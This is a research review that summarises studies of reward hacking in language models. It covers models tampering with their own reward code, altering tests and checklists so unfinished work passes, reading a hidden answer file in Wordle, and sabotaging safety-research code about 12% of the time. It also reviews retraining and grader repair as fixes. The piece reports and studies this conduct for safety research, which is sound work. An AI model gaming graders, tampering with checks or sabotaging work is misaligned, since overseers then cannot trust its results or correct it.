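### What retraining removed

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the grader without doing the intended task. In two Anthropic studies, researchers trained models with graders that allowed this, then tried to undo the effects.

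Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a model on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In early tasks it could earn reward by flattering the user, and in a later one by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then tested it on a task where it could change the code that calculated its own reward, which it had never done in training. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), while a model that had not been trained on the gameable tasks never did so in 100,000 trials.

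They also retrained a model not to game the early tasks, which made tampering with later tasks less common but did not eliminate it. This is the closest evidence of a lasting effect from lenient early grading in a language model, but the retraining targeted flattery and relied on generalisation to stop the tampering. Punishing the tampering itself might have worked better. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones could respond differently.

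In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues first gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through extra documents or instructions. They then trained it on real coding tasks, taken from Anthropic's own training, where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also started misbehaving in ways that no grader had rewarded. For example, when they asked it to work on software for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

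The team then gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. The model behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The training seems to have corrected its behavior only in the kind of situation it covered. This fits the Price equation, since an update can select only among the attempts the model makes in training. Safety training on more varied situations worked better.

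Preventing the cheating also worked, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. With that instruction, the model still learned to cheat but didn't develop most of the wider misbehaviour. So the effect of the same lenient grader depended on what the model had been told about it. Fournier's robot arm similarly received the current tolerance as an input.

### Repairing the grader during training

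The safety training in these studies was a separate stage, but a trainer can also repair the grader while the original training continues. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, did this for clinical counselling and creative writing. The grader was a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Another language model periodically checked recent answers for undesirable patterns that the grader seemed to reward, and wrote penalties for them.

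Without the penalties, these patterns spread to most of the model's answers, and even to its reasoning, which the grader did not score. The grader's scores kept rising, while results on outside tests eventually got worse. With the penalties, the patterns stayed limited and training could improve the model for longer. Repairing a grader partway through training can evidently limit a habit. But Baldo and colleagues compared the repaired grader only with an unrepaired one. Finding out whether the early flaws had a lasting effect would require a comparison with a grader that had the penalties from the first step.

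*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) provides the other half of such a comparison. It repairs flawed rewards for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, then trains new agents from scratch on the repaired rewards. The new agents did almost as well as possible in all three, although performance on the glucose task got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. These agents had never seen the flawed rewards, so their success shows that the repair was good, but not whether habits learned under a flawed reward persist. None of these experiments compares a model that trained through the repair with one that had the repaired grader all along, so none isolates the effect of the early phase.

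A habit may come back even after it seems to have gone. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems in a setup where the models could alter the tests that graded them. For about ten steps, both models tried to alter the tests and mostly failed. They then tried to solve the problems honestly for some 15 steps. When this brought too little reward, they went back to altering the tests, this time successfully. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

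The honest phase lasted longer when honest solutions brought more reward. With easier problems, one of the two models never went back to altering the tests. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, both models went back sooner. This resembles resurgence in rats, in which an old response returns when the current one is no longer rewarded, except that the models used a different method when they went back. The flaw stayed open throughout, so altering the tests was still rewarded. If the flaw were actually fixed, the same attempts would get no reward, and the risk of a return would be greatest if the trainer later introduced a new flaw or much harder problems.

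Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, suggest that encouraging exploration may not be enough to break such habits. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid games in which the visible reward differed from the designer's real goal. The models settled on strategies that brought early reward before they had found safer ones. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor adjustments to a training term that rewards varied choices solved this. Here too the flawed reward stayed in place, so the models were under less pressure to change than they would be with a corrected one.

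### Rewards that ignore the answer

A grader can be so unreliable that its verdicts are unrelated to the answers. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) tested how such grading affects a model's later learning, using a design from animal experiments. In the original version, one dog could stop a series of electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks but could not stop them. The partners later often failed to learn to escape a new kind of shock.

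Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, Schulz trained both copies on a new version of the game with different symbols. The copies whose rewards had followed their answers learned faster in all eight pairs, gaining 4.0 percentage points more of the available reward on average during the test. Both kinds of copy were equally good after 16 updates on the new version.

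Another comparison suggests that meaningless rewards did not damage the slower copies. Schulz also trained copies that received no rewards in the game, using eight new starting models.

| Comparison | Difference in gain on the new game, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rewards that followed the answers, compared with no rewards | +3.8 |
| Unrelated rewards, compared with no rewards | +0.6, which could be chance |
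| Rewards that followed the answers, compared with unrelated rewards | +3.2 |

The unrelated rewards did little or no harm, but they did not provide a benefit that meaningful rewards did. An early SpireZero, by contrast, lost plasticity and became worse at learning than an untrained network.

Some of the benefit came from practice, because the copies with meaningful rewards had given the rewarded answer almost every time. In a second experiment, Schulz removed that difference by writing all the answers in advance. Both copies in a pair trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards followed a rule. That copy again learned a new task faster, in all 16 pairs, by 8.7 points. This experiment had no copies without rewards, so it can't show whether the rule-based rewards helped or the other rewards hurt.

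The result suggests that a lenient early grader with almost random verdicts would waste training time more than it would damage the model. A grader that passed everything would do even less damage under GRPO, because identical rewards produce no update. Schulz suspects that moderately noisy graders also slow later learning a little, but the experiments compared only the two extremes, on very simple games.

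### Repetition within one conversation

A model can also repeat an exploit without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play the word-guessing game Wordle ten times in a row, with a record of earlier games still in view. The answer to each game was in a hidden file that the models could find. Three of the five models sometimes looked, often only after several games. Once a model had looked, it almost always looked again in later games, which is why Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive".

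The models' weights didn't change between games, so this persistence differs from a habit left by training. A model that opens the file in game four still has that success, and the file's location, in its context in game five. Differences between the models may also explain part of the pattern, because those more inclined to cheat would be more likely both to start and to continue.

Starting a new conversation would test whether the model's repeated cheating depended on the record of earlier games. If the model then cheated no more often than in its first game, the repetition had depended on that record. If trainers instead rewarded the model for winning the ten games, its weights could change in ways that made cheating more likely, and that change would persist in new conversations.
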